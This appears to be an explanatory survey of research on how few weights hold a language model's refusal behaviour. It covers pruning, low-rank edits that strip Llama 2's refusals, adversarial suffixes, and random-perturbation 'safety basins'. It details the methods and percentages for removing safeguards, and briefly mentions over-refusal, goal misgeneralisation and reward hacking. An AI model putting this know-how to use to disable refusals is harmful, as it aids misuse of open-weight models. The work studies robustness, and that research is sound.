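# How few weights hold a language model's safety behaviour, and how far they can be moved before it fails

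## What it means for safety to be fragile in a model's weights

A large language model produces text one piece at a time, using billions of numbers it acquired in training, called weights or parameters. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on committing fraud, and this behaviour depends on the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic. Researchers can edit the weights directly to find out how large a change stops the refusals. A small change is often enough, so they call the model's safety fragile, or brittle.

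Two studies shaped most of the later work. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, deleted carefully chosen weights. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved all the weights at random. In both studies, and in nearly all the later work, "safety" means only that the model refuses harmful requests, and "losing safety" means that it answers them.

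### Weights, layers and matrices

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The smallest Llama 2 model, which Meta released in 2023 and both founding studies edited, uses lists of 4,096 entries and passes them through 32 layers. Each layer holds several weight matrices (rectangular tables of weights), and multiplying a list by a matrix gives a new list in which every entry is a weighted sum of the old entries. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

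The matrices come in two main kinds. Attention matrices carry information between positions in the text, so a model processing a pronoun can use information from the noun it stands for. MLP (multilayer perceptron) matrices work on each position separately. Refusal seems to depend more on the MLP matrices. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) took pairs of models, one trained to refuse and one not, and copied matrices from the first into the second. Copying the MLP matrices restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying the attention matrices, on every set of malicious requests in the study. Some of that gap may be due to size, since MLP matrices hold about two thirds of the weights in each layer of the smallest Llama 2. Adding further layers from the refusing model sometimes lowered refusal, so what a layer contributes depends on which other layers are present.

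The simplest way to edit a matrix is to set individual weights to zero, which researchers call pruning. Another is to remove a direction, which is a fixed pattern across the list of numbers the matrix outputs (entry 12 up, entry 900 down, and so on). The matrix can then no longer produce that pattern. Removing a direction may change nearly every weight in the matrix, but it is a small edit in another sense, because it removes one pattern out of as many as 4,096.

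### How a model comes to refuse

Nearly all of a model's training is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token of existing text and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to make the right token more probable. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes pretraining on 2 trillion tokens. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests.

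Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on prompts paired with good responses. Meta used 27,540 such pairs written by hired annotators. In one, the prompt asks for a brutal roast with swearing, and the response apologises, declines and suggests something kinder. Training on such pairs makes the model more likely to refuse similar requests.

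Preference optimisation comes next. For Llama 2, annotators made over 1.4 million comparisons, each time marking the better of two responses. Meta used these comparisons to train reward models, which are separate networks that score responses, and then adjusted the chat model to produce responses with higher scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because the two can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for a bomb help the person who asked but are unsafe. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a newer method, uses no reward model and instead trains the chat model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

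Current pipelines have more stages but the same outline. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe one in unusual detail for two open models from Swiss public institutions. Pretraining covered 15 trillion tokens, then another 4 trillion for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. Both models then went through supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers such as mathematics and code, then DPO. The smaller model also had a short final stage of training on 8,354 safety prompts to bring it closer to a published charter of values.

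Of the 3,707,851 text examples in the supervised stage, 13,765 (about 0.4%) came from the dedicated safety dataset, though the preference data also included safety prompts. When the team repeated a small body of instruction data five times late in pretraining, benchmark scores rose but safety behaviour got worse, which they attribute to overfitting on the few refusals in that data. A behaviour that makes up so little of the training could plausibly take up few of the weights too, but the amount of data is only a loose guide to that.

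Customers also fine-tune models. A company that wants a model for its own documents trains it a little further on its own examples, and each run changes the weights. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to stop both Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from refusing harmful requests.

### How researchers score refusal

In the standard test, researchers send a model a list of harmful requests and measure the share it answers, called the attack success rate (ASR). The term is used even when the tester simply asks, without attacking the model. Wei and colleagues used 100 requests from AdvBench, a public list, and Peng and colleagues used 80 from the same list.

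A harm judge decides which responses count as answers, and it may be a person, another language model or a simple rule. Both founding studies used a rule that searches the response for phrases typical of a refusal, such as an apology, and records a successful attack if it finds none. The rule is fast and roughly accurate. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), a study of models with whole layers removed, checked a similar phrase-matcher against 240 responses that one of the researchers had labelled without knowing which model produced them, and the two agreed on 92%. But a phrase-matcher can mistake other text for a refusal. Peng and colleagues gave a base model the chat format of its refusing sibling model, which includes the developer's standing instructions. The base model repeated those instructions back, and the phrase-matcher counted this as a refusal.

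A worse problem is that a phrase-matcher counts gibberish as a failure to refuse, because it contains no apology. An edit that wrecks the model therefore looks the same as one that removes its refusals, so researchers also report utility, the model's score on ordinary tasks. Wei and colleagues averaged scores on six short tests of reading comprehension, reasoning and common sense. A stricter judge that counts only harmful answers can make the opposite error, because a damaged model that gives fewer of them looks safer. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorted responses into coherent refusals, coherent harmful answers and incoherent output. With half the weights removed, harmful answers became rarer, mainly because so much of the output was incoherent.

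A low attack success rate (ASR) is not good in itself, since a model that refuses every prompt scores zero. Before any pruning, one Qwen model in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* refused 97% of the unsafe prompts but also 51% of the harmless ones.

### Two measurements

The first measurement is how few weights one can delete before the model stops refusing harmful requests. Researchers give each weight an attribution score, which estimates how much it matters for a given behaviour. They score the weights once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary requests paired with ordinary answers. They then delete the weights that score high on the first set and low on the second, and test the model again. If the ASR has jumped and utility has not dropped much, the deleted share of all weights is the sparsity fraction. A smaller fraction means a more fragile model. Wei and colleagues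 put it at about 3% for the Llama 2 chat models, but the figure depends on their procedure as well as the model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) scored weights differently and reduced refusals by deleting about 2,600 times fewer.

The second measurement changes all the weights at once instead of selecting some of them. One can think of a model as a point in a space with one axis for every weight, so changing the weights moves the point. Researchers pick a random direction in this space and move the model along it in short steps, testing its refusals after each one. Peng and colleagues found that refusals hold up within a certain distance and then collapse abruptly. They named the region where refusals stay intact the safety basin. A wide basin means the model is robust. They also proposed a score, VISAGE, which averages the model's margin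 of safety over many randomly moved copies.

A model's safety can look fragile when measured by how few weights hold it, yet robust when measured by how far the weights can be moved before it fails. The 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model stops refusing harmful requests when a well-chosen 3% of its weights are deleted, but it keeps refusing under random changes to its weights within a certain range. Both results can hold because a random change is spread thinly over billions of weights, whereas the deletion targets the weights that an attribution score identifies as important.

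### Why anyone measures this

Fragile safety matters in practice because many capable models are public. Meta released Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. The Apertus weights have a permissive licence, and their download page records the user's agreement to a policy. Anyone who has the file can edit it. If an easy edit removes the refusals, then refusal training does little to stop a determined person. Wei and colleagues, defending the release of their own method, point out that Llama 2 also exists as a base model with no safety guardrails, and that fine-tuning already removes refusals easily. The defence is fair, but it also means that the sparsity fraction does not determine how hard these models are to misuse, since an attacker will use whichever method is easiest.

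The other, more ambitious reason is that the weights may hold information about safety that the model's answers do not reveal. Wei and colleagues suggest that sparsity could serve as a "model-intrinsic metric" of brittleness, to complement red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Peng and colleagues make a similar case for VISAGE. Their four models answered between 0.19% and 2.5% of 520 harmful requests, so an ordinary test barely separates them, yet their VISAGE scores differ.

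Such a metric would bear on an old worry that AI systems' capabilities will outrun their alignment (roughly, the match between what a system aims at and what people want from it). In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to carry over to situations far from its training, but its alignment will prove "shallow" and will not. He argues that many different tasks reinforce the same accurate ways of thinking, while nothing comparable moves a system's goals towards the ones its developers intended. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, written at Goodfire AI, adds an example. If a model has learned a false rule about logarithms, the failure of its simulated bridge will expose the error, but no such failure will expose a slight drive to make users dependent on it, so the model has no reason of its own to correct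 that drive.

Others, including Beren Millidge in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), expect the reverse. Millidge argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one, and that models absorb human values from ordinary text during pretraining. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much future systems will learn without supervision.

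Soares's shallowness concerns how a model behaves in new situations, so measurements made by editing weights don't test it directly. Treating fragility in the weights as evidence of shallowness assumes that behaviour which depends on few weights will also fail in unfamiliar circumstances. That may be true, but it needs its own evidence.

The second gap is wider, because refusing harmful requests is much narrower than having good aims. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a game-playing system that its developers rewarded for picking up a coin. Early on, the coin always lay in the same place, so the system learned to go to that place and behaved correctly in training despite having the wrong aim. A chat model could likewise refuse every request on AdvBench and still deceive its users or cheat on its tasks. OpenAI tested whether training in good character carries over to new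 settings by looking at truthfulness, openness to correction, deception and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring), none of which can be measured by counting refusals.

If safety became more fragile with each generation of models, so that smaller deletions or shorter moves ended refusals, one worrying explanation would be that developers were making models more capable without making their safety more robust. The fraction of weights needed for safety could also fall simply because models grew. Three percent of 7 billion weights is 210 million. If a 70-billion-weight model also needs 210 million weights to recognise and decline a harmful request, its sparsity fraction is 0.3%, though its refusals are no weaker. Better attribution methods would also lower the fraction without any change in the models.

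A fall in fragility would suggest that refusal had become more tightly bound up with the model's other behaviour, or at least that it had more support in the weights. Peng and colleagues did see a wider basin in a larger model. But a larger network may tolerate noise better in all its behaviour, so researchers would need to measure capability under the same changes to tell whether the wider basin is specific to safety. Developers can also train for robustness directly. Dashtbani (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, gradually removed the neurons most critical for safety during fine-tuning and used preference optimisation to rebuild refusal in other parts of the model. The resulting models were much more robust to pruning and to many jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals). This gain is real, but it came from a change in the training recipe, so a developer who adopted it would see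 fragility fall whether or not the model's aims had kept up with its abilities.

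## Removing refusals by deleting weights or directions

Wei and colleagues wanted to find the smallest set of weights that a chat model needs for refusing and for little else. Such weights are hard to isolate because refusing also relies on general abilities. To refuse a request for five steps to commit fraud, a model has to parse the sentence, connect fraud with illegality and produce a grammatical reply. Many weights that matter for refusing therefore matter for everything the model does, and deleting those would show only that a broken model no longer refuses. So they also scored the weights on ordinary answers, and deleted only the safety-critical ones, which rank high for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

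### Two ways to score a weight

The scores come from calibration sets, which are collections of prompts paired with responses. For refusals, Wei and colleagues put 420 AdvBench requests to the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model and kept the replies in which it declined. They held back another 100 requests for testing. For ordinary answers they used Alpaca-Cleaned, a public collection of everyday instructions, after filtering out anything related to safety. Each scoring run sampled 128 pairs. (They call single weights "neurons", a word that usually means a whole row or column of a matrix.)

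One of their two scores, SNIP, goes back to Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, who used it to thin out image-recognition networks before training. It starts from the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a recorded response. If the model would readily produce that refusal again, the loss is low. The direct way to measure a weight's importance is to set it to zero, run the calibration set again and see how far the loss moves, but for this model that would take nearly seven billion runs. Gradients offer a shortcut. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and one backward pass through the network gives it for every weight at once. Multiplying the weight by its gradient estimates how much the loss would move if the weight went to zero, assuming the rate stays constant on the way:

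SNIP score = average over the calibration set of |weight × gradient of the loss|

Each score estimates the effect of deleting one weight while all the others stay in place. When an experiment deletes about 160 million weights together, the scores cannot account for weights that can substitute for each other.

The absolute value discards the sign, so a high score means that deleting the weight would greatly raise or lower the loss. Some high-scoring "safety" weights may therefore work against refusal. Lee and colleagues had a good reason to ignore the sign, since their networks were still untrained and any influential connection was worth keeping. That reason is weaker for a trained model, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* keeps the sign when it scores weights for deletion.

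The other score, Wanda, needs no loss and no gradient. Each entry in a matrix's output is a sum of weights multiplied by inputs, so deleting one weight changes that entry by exactly the weight times its input. Wanda measures the size of that change over the whole calibration set:

Wanda score = |weight| × size of its input

"Size" here means the square root of the summed squares of the input across tokens, and Wei and colleagues count only tokens in the response. The inputs matter because a few entries in a large model's internal lists are about 100 times larger than the rest, and a small weight attached to one of them can affect the output more than a large weight elsewhere. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the score to shrink models by deleting the weights that matter least. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of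 the weights in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 base model lowered its average accuracy on seven tasks from 59.7% to 56.2%, while deleting the half with the smallest weights, regardless of input, lowered it to 51.1%. Wanda therefore tracks importance, and using it to find safety-critical weights means starting from the highest scores.

On a single token, Wanda and SNIP would rank the weights in a row identically, because those weights all feed the same output entry and the loss's sensitivity to that entry scales their SNIP scores equally. Over many tokens, the rankings can differ. Wanda counts each token by the size of the input, whereas SNIP also accounts for how strongly the loss depends on the output at that token and lets contributions of opposite sign cancel.

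### A row of ten weights

The table below shows a made-up row of a matrix, with ten weights that together produce one output entry. Each calibration set holds a single prompt and response to keep the example small. Where two numbers are separated by a slash, the first comes from the refusal and the second from the ordinary answer.

| Weight | Value | Input size | Wanda score | Gradient size | SNIP score |
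|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 / 2 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 4 / 4 | 8.0 / 8.0 | 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.60 / 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 60 / 50 | 6.0 / 5.0 | 1.0 / 6.0 | 0.10 / 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 5 / 1 | 5.0 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.50 / 0.10 |
| 5 | −0.4 | 3 / 5 | 1.2 / 2.0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1 / 1 | 3.0 / 3.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 10 / 2 | 2.0 / 0.4 | 3.5 / 0.5 | 0.70 / 0.10 |
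| 8 | −1.5 | 1 / 4 | 1.5 / 6.0 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.15 / 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 3 / 3 | 2.4 / 2.4 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.04 / 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1 / 2 | 0.6 / 1.2 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.06 / 0.06 |

Suppose we call the top three weights in each ranking important. By Wanda, the refusal depends most on weights 2, 3 and 4. Weight 3 is the smallest in the row, but it ranks high because its input is enormous. The ordinary answer depends most on weights 2, 8 and 3, so deleting all three refusal weights would also delete two of the three that matter most for ordinary text. Subtracting the second list from the first leaves only weight 4.

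SNIP ranks weights 7, 2 and 4 highest for the refusal and weights 2, 3 and 8 highest for the ordinary answer, so subtracting the second set from the first leaves weights 7 and 4. Wanda ranks weight 7 only sixth for the refusal because it changes the output little. SNIP ranks it first because the loss on the refusal is unusually sensitive to that small change. The two scores agree on one weight and disagree on another, even with the same row and data.

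Wei and colleagues call this subtraction the set difference. They take the top q% of weights for safety in each row and exclude any that are also in the top p% for utility. Ranking within rows follows Sun and colleagues, who found that language models perform better after pruning when every row loses the same share of weights. With both cut-offs at 5%, the remaining weights, which are the ones deleted, make up 2.41% of the total, so roughly half of the top safety weights were also top utility weights. If the two lists were unrelated, only one in twenty would have been.

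### What the deletions did to Llama 2

The unedited 7-billion-weight chat model refused all 100 test requests and averaged 0.58 on the six ordinary tasks. Wei and colleagues deleted weights chosen by SNIP with the set difference, then measured the attack success rate (ASR) in three tests. The plain test included the developer's standing instructions, which the other two left out. The suffix test appended strings that an optimiser had found effective at getting past refusals. The sampling test drew five responses with the model's choices made more random, and counted a success if any of the five was not a refusal.

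| Weights deleted | ASR, plain | ASR, suffix | ASR, sampling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63% | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 0.86% | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 0.94% | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 2.03% | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 2.41% | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 2.99% | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.52 |

When less than 1% of the weights are deleted, the damage shows mainly under adversarial testing. The most striking case is the model with 0.86% deleted, which scores exactly as well as before on ordinary tasks and refuses 94 of 100 plain harmful requests, but answers nearly all of them (0.97) when an adversarial suffix is attached. Some of that weakness was there before the deletion, since some suffixes also worked on the unedited 7-billion-weight model.

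Plain refusals collapse somewhere between 1% and 2%. By 2.41%, the model answers 92 of the 100 requests, and its accuracy has fallen seven points to 0.51. That loss is larger than it looks, because guessing alone earns a good share of the marks on these tests. With only 100 requests, differences such as 0.87 versus 0.92 are too small to mean much.

The well-known "3%" is an upper bound on the share of weights that must be deleted to remove refusals, because it comes from one search. In that search, Wei and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0.1% to 90% and published the combinations that removed the most refusals with the least loss of accuracy.

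Deleting the weights with the highest SNIP or Wanda safety scores, without taking the set difference, ended refusals completely but also reduced accuracy to about 0.35, roughly chance level. Wei and colleagues suggest that such a model loses its safety along with its ability to write grammatically.

*Mask2Shield* (2026) removes a growing share of the MLP dimensions that score highest for refusal from a model trained to withstand such deletions. A second model then checks whether each of 313 outputs is valid. All are valid with up to 2% removed, but only 213 are valid at 5% and none at 10%. Because no outputs are valid at 10%, the ASR at that level doesn't measure safety, whichever judge is used.

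Two further comparisons show that ranking weights by safety score carries information. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the lowest safety scores, accuracy stayed above 0.5 as deletions increased, and the model became slightly more resistant to the sampling test. Deleting weights at random pushed accuracy below 0.5 once a tenth of them were gone, and it also weakened refusals. The set-difference results lack a more direct control, which would be to delete a random 2.41% of the weights and check that refusals survive.

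The second comparison was with probing, a common way to look for a behaviour inside a network. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads (the units of its attention layers) to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. More than half of the classifiers were over 95% accurate, and the worst reached 78%. But deleting the heads with the best classifiers removed fewer refusals, at any given level of model accuracy, than deleting the weights selected by the set difference. Information about harm is present almost everywhere in the attention layers, so finding it in a head does not show that refusals depend on that head.

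They also scored the weights on only the opening judgement of each refusal, such as an apology, instead of the full reply, and the results were much the same. This fits with a judge that looks for the same kinds of phrase. It also means that the experiment finds the weights that help the model start a refusal. Any explanation that follows, such as why fraud is wrong, has little effect on which weights it finds.

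### Removing directions

Wei and colleagues also made low-rank edits, which remove a few directions from a matrix's output. To choose the directions, they ran the refusals through the model and recorded each matrix's output, a list of numbers, at every token of the response. For each matrix, these lists form the columns of a table. Singular value decomposition finds the direction that accounts for more of the total size of the table's entries than any other, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. This method, which they call ActSVD, ranks directions by how much they contribute to the matrix's output while the model is refusing. If W is the original matrix and the columns of U are the top r directions, then UUᵀW keeps only those directions. Of all matrices restricted to r directions, it most closely reproduces the original outputs on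 that data.

The overlap with ordinary ability is even worse here. Removing just the single most important safety direction from each matrix, out of as many as 4,096, cut accuracy from 0.58 to 0.38. The remedy is again to protect whatever ordinary text uses. Write Πˢ for the operation that keeps only the top safety directions, and Πᵘ for the one that keeps only the top utility directions. The part to subtract from the matrix is

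ΔW = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W

where I is the operation that leaves everything unchanged. In words, it is the part of the matrix's output that lies along safety directions, minus anything that lies along utility directions. Wei and colleagues call this orthogonal projection.

Suppose outputs have two entries, and ordinary text mostly uses the direction (1, 0) while refusals mostly use (0.6, 0.8). Removing the refusal direction outright turns a typical refusal output, (0.6, 0.8), into (0, 0). It also turns a typical ordinary output, (1, 0), into (0.64, −0.48), removing more than a third of the component that ordinary text mostly uses. With the projection, the refusal output becomes (0.6, 0) and the ordinary output becomes (1, −0.48). This preserves the main ordinary component, but the second entry is −0.48 instead of 0. The protection is therefore partial, and only testing the edited model can show how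 much the remaining disturbance matters.

For Llama 2, the number of directions removed and protected mattered very little. Removing the top 6 safety directions from each matrix while protecting the top 96 utility directions gave a plain ASR of 0.71 and a suffix ASR of 0.97, with accuracy still at 0.58. Removing the top 96 safety directions while protecting 646 utility directions gave a plain ASR of 0.67. Wei and colleagues summarise the rank results as 2.5% because all their successful edits involved fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions, but six directions are only 0.15%.

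These percentages can't be compared with the ones for single weights, since even a six-direction edit can change nearly every weight. The edit is small only in how few numbers it takes to specify, which is about 49,000 for a square matrix with 4,096 rows, compared with nearly 17 million for the matrix itself. The low-rank edits reduced accuracy less than the deletions did but left more refusals in place.

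Wei and colleagues found that safety and utility overlap less in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices, both for individual weights and for directions. For weights, they compared the top 5% for safety with the top 5% for utility in every matrix. For directions, they compared the top 100 for safety with the top 100 for utility, using a measure that is 0 when the two groups are at right angles and 1 when they span the same space. These results agree with the copying experiment in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, in which MLP matrices restored more refusal than attention matrices did.

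### A rerun with far fewer deletions

Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, repeated the experiment on the same model, using a Wanda-type score, the set difference and the same split of AdvBench. They were concerned about hardware, because a language model stored on a phone or other small device is exposed to memory faults, and a fault in the right place would persist through every later use of the model.

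Deleting 2.95% of the weights across all matrices gave a plain ASR of 91%, close to the original result even though the score was different. When deletions were confined to one kind of matrix at a time, the last matrix in each MLP, which writes the MLP's result back into the model's running list of numbers, was the most sensitive. Deleting 0.19% of the whole model's weights there, or about 13 million, gave an ASR of 53%. Accuracy on a compact set of benchmarks fell from 52.2% before any edit to 51.6%. Deletions in the corresponding attention matrix had much less effect, giving an ASR of 20% with 0.04% of the weights removed.

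Deleting about 3% of the weights ended over nine-tenths of refusals, while deleting 0.19% ended about half, so the difference is not a fifteenfold fall in the sparsity fraction for the same outcome. The sparsity fraction is a point on a curve, and it depends on how many refusals must disappear before safety counts as having collapsed. The rerun suggests that the curve is steep at the start. Wei and colleagues needed to delete 0.94% of the weights, spread over all the matrices, for an ASR of only 21%.

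Karamat and Chamon also repeated the low-rank edit, then kept only the largest entries of the weight change. The full edit gave an ASR of 87%. Keeping the largest 10% of entries gave 71%, and keeping the largest 1% gave 36%. So much of the effect comes from a minority of weights, even when the edit is defined by directions.

The study leaves comparisons with random deletion, and with deletion by weight size alone, to future work. Because the experiment targets only one kind of matrix, those comparisons are needed to tell how much of the 53% is due to the score and how much to the location. Benchmark accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the deletion did not simply damage the model, though a small benchmark may miss a slight decline.

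### Is there a separate safety subspace?

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models, including the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, and found no separate "safety subspace" that developers could lock before anyone fine-tunes the model. The fact that a handful of directions can be removed with almost no harm to the rest of the model might suggest that such a region exists.

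Researchers subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get the change made by alignment training. Singular value decomposition of this change gives the directions in which training moved each matrix most, which are natural candidates for a safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, in a separate run, on 4,000 harmful requests with harmful answers. The share of weight movement along the candidate directions was about the same in both runs. If those directions were specific to safety, the share should have been larger in the harmful run.

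Fine-tuning changes along the candidate directions still have larger effects than changes along random ones, whatever the training was for. Ponkshe and colleagues applied only the part of each change that lay along the top quarter of the candidate directions, and compared it with the part along an equal number of random directions. In the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, accuracy on mathematics was 0.53 with the candidate directions and 0.50 with the random ones. Harmfulness, which another language model scored from 1 to 5, was 1.80 with the candidate directions and 1.65 with the random ones. The researchers conclude that the candidate directions reflect general learning.

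The symmetry is less convincing in Llama 2. The candidate directions raised harmfulness to 2.34, compared with 1.91 for random directions, while the mathematics scores were nearly the same, at 0.24 and 0.23. The candidate directions seem to matter more for harmful behaviour than for mathematics in this model, though they are far from exclusive to it.

Filtering gave no better separation. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture that was one-fifth harmful, then removed the candidate directions from the resulting change. This reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced the gain in mathematics. They also compared the main directions of the different changes. The largest overlap was never between the changes from alignment and harmful training, although one would expect those two to share a subspace because they push refusals in opposite ways. In models trained only on safe answers,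 the safety change overlapped most with the mathematics change.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradients from refusal examples lie in a small number of directions, and that a single general example gives almost the same direction as a whole batch. This is compatible with the sharing that Ponkshe and colleagues describe, because a behaviour can depend on a few directions that other behaviours also use.

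The removal experiments are also compatible with this finding. Wei and colleagues ran into the same entanglement when removing one top safety direction ruined the model, and their edits worked only after they excluded from the deletion everything that ordinary text also uses. Deleting what remained was enough to stop refusals in one particular model, on one kind of prompt. Ponkshe and colleagues likewise accept that a given model has directions along which its refusals are very sensitive, but they deny that these form a stable subspace that is specific to safety and would survive further training. Their tests cover only linear subspaces, so a safety region with a more complicated shape remains possible.

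### What a successful deletion proves

If deleting certain weights stops refusals and leaves ordinary ability mostly intact, then the model needed those weights to refuse. This applies only to the model as it stood, since further training might rebuild refusal without them. The weights are also not enough by themselves. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, which deletes weights that support harmful answers, notes that keeping only the selected weights and zeroing the others would leave no working model. The same holds for refusal, which also depends on the weights for reading and writing that the set difference deliberately protects.

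About half of the top safety weights stayed in the model because it also relies on them for ordinary text. These weights presumably contribute a good deal to refusals, so we can't say that the deleted 3% holds all of the model's safety behaviour.

Research on other behaviours gives more reason for caution. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined an earlier result in which editing 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads made its answers more truthful. A standard edit worked far better on those 16 heads than on random ones, which seemed strong evidence that truthfulness was located there. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads did as well as the selected ones, which did about as well as retraining across the attention layers. Five of 24 randomly chosen single heads were just as effective alone. For factual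 knowledge, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that knowing the layer where a standard method locates a fact doesn't help in choosing which layer to edit to overwrite it.

Those studies added or rewrote something, and a trained edit can easily create behaviour wherever it is applied. Deletion only removes what is already there, so if deleting weights stops refusals, that is better evidence that the original model was using them. Removing other weights might still have the same effect.

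Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested how much the selected weights depend on the data used to find them. They scored the weights of several models on ten sets of harmful requests and measured the overlap, meaning the number of weights selected with all ten sets as a share of those selected with at least one. For SNIP on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, the overlap was 29% to 42%, depending on the cut-off, and 17% to 24% after the set difference. Wanda's overlap was higher, at 57% to 72% before the set difference and 27% to 35% after it. Sets with similar requests tended to produce similar selections.

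Li and colleagues take this as a sign that present methods find no stable safety region, and perhaps that none exists. The test is strict, since a weight that just misses the cut-off in one of the ten sets no longer counts as shared. Ten random selections of the same size would share almost no weights, so a 17% overlap suggests a real core. It is not known whether deleting that core alone would end refusals. But the result does rule out treating the particular weights deleted in one experiment as a fixed part of the model. Fine-tuning gives another reason not to treat them that way, because the model still stopped refusing when Wei and colleagues froze the top-scoring safety weights and trained the others on 50 ordinary examples.

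## Random changes to the weights and the safety basin

Deleting weights requires a method for choosing them, and different methods choose different weights. Peng and colleagues avoided the choice by changing every weight at random. This tests whether the model keeps refusing when its weights shift slightly, rather than which weights its refusals depend on. If refusals vanished after any small shift, they would depend on the weights staying almost exactly where training left them.

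### Moving a model at random

Write θ for the full list of a model's weights. To explore one line through weight space, pick a direction d̂, which is a second list of the same length, and compute

f(α) = S(θ + αd̂)

Here α sets how far the weights move, and S measures the safety of the resulting model. Peng and colleagues use the attack success rate (ASR) for S, so a low value means a safe model. Setting α to 0 gives the original model, and negative values move the weights in the opposite direction.

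The direction starts as a random draw, with one number from a bell curve for each weight. Used as it stands, it would change all weights by about the same amount, which would swamp a layer of small weights and barely disturb a layer of large ones. So Peng and colleagues rescale it layer by layer:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖

The subscript i marks the layer, and the bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which acts as the layer's length. After this layer normalisation, α = 0.1 means that the change to each layer is a tenth as long as the layer itself.

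Suppose a matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and its weights have a typical (root-mean-square) size of 0.02. Its norm is 0.02 × 4,096, or about 82. At α = 0.1, the random change has a norm of about 8.2, spread over nearly 17 million weights, so each weight typically changes by about 0.002.

The two-dimensional version uses two random directions and produces a map instead of a line:

f(α, β) = S(θ + αd̂₁ + βd̂₂)

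The directions should be at right angles, and with this many weights, randomly chosen directions nearly are. The cosine between two directions is 0 at a right angle and 1 when they coincide. For two random directions in a space of n weights, its typical size is √(2/(πn)), or about 0.00001 for 7 billion weights.

### A flat floor with steep walls

Peng and colleagues tested four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral (version 0.2) and Vicuna (version 1.5), which its developers fine-tuned from the Llama 2 base model. They took 20 steps along each axis between −0.5 and 0.5 and sent each resulting model the first 80 AdvBench requests. One line takes about 1,600 responses, and one map about 32,000. Each model always produced its most probable next token, so any change in a response came from the change in weights, not from random sampling.

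Peng and colleagues moved the weights in a straight line from the Llama 2 base model to the chat model and found that the attack success rate (ASR) was level for some distance around the chat model. Earlier work gave reason to expect a sharp change there, since fine-tuning on ten harmful examples is enough to end refusals. In random directions, the ASR of all four models also stayed close to its original value up to a certain distance, then climbed abruptly until the model refused nothing. Plotted with ASR as height, this looks like a bowl with a flat floor and steep walls, hence the name safety basin. Capability scores, by contrast, declined gradually in their plots. The basins differed in depth and width from model to model, and the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 had a wider one than the smaller Llama 2.

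The steps are about 0.05 apart, so it is a little unclear how abrupt the collapse is. A drop that looks vertical on this grid could be a slope that spans a twentieth of each layer's length.

Llama 2 still showed a similar basin when Llama Guard 2, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, replaced the phrase-matcher as the judge of its responses. It also showed a similar basin on a second list of requests, built around 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit.

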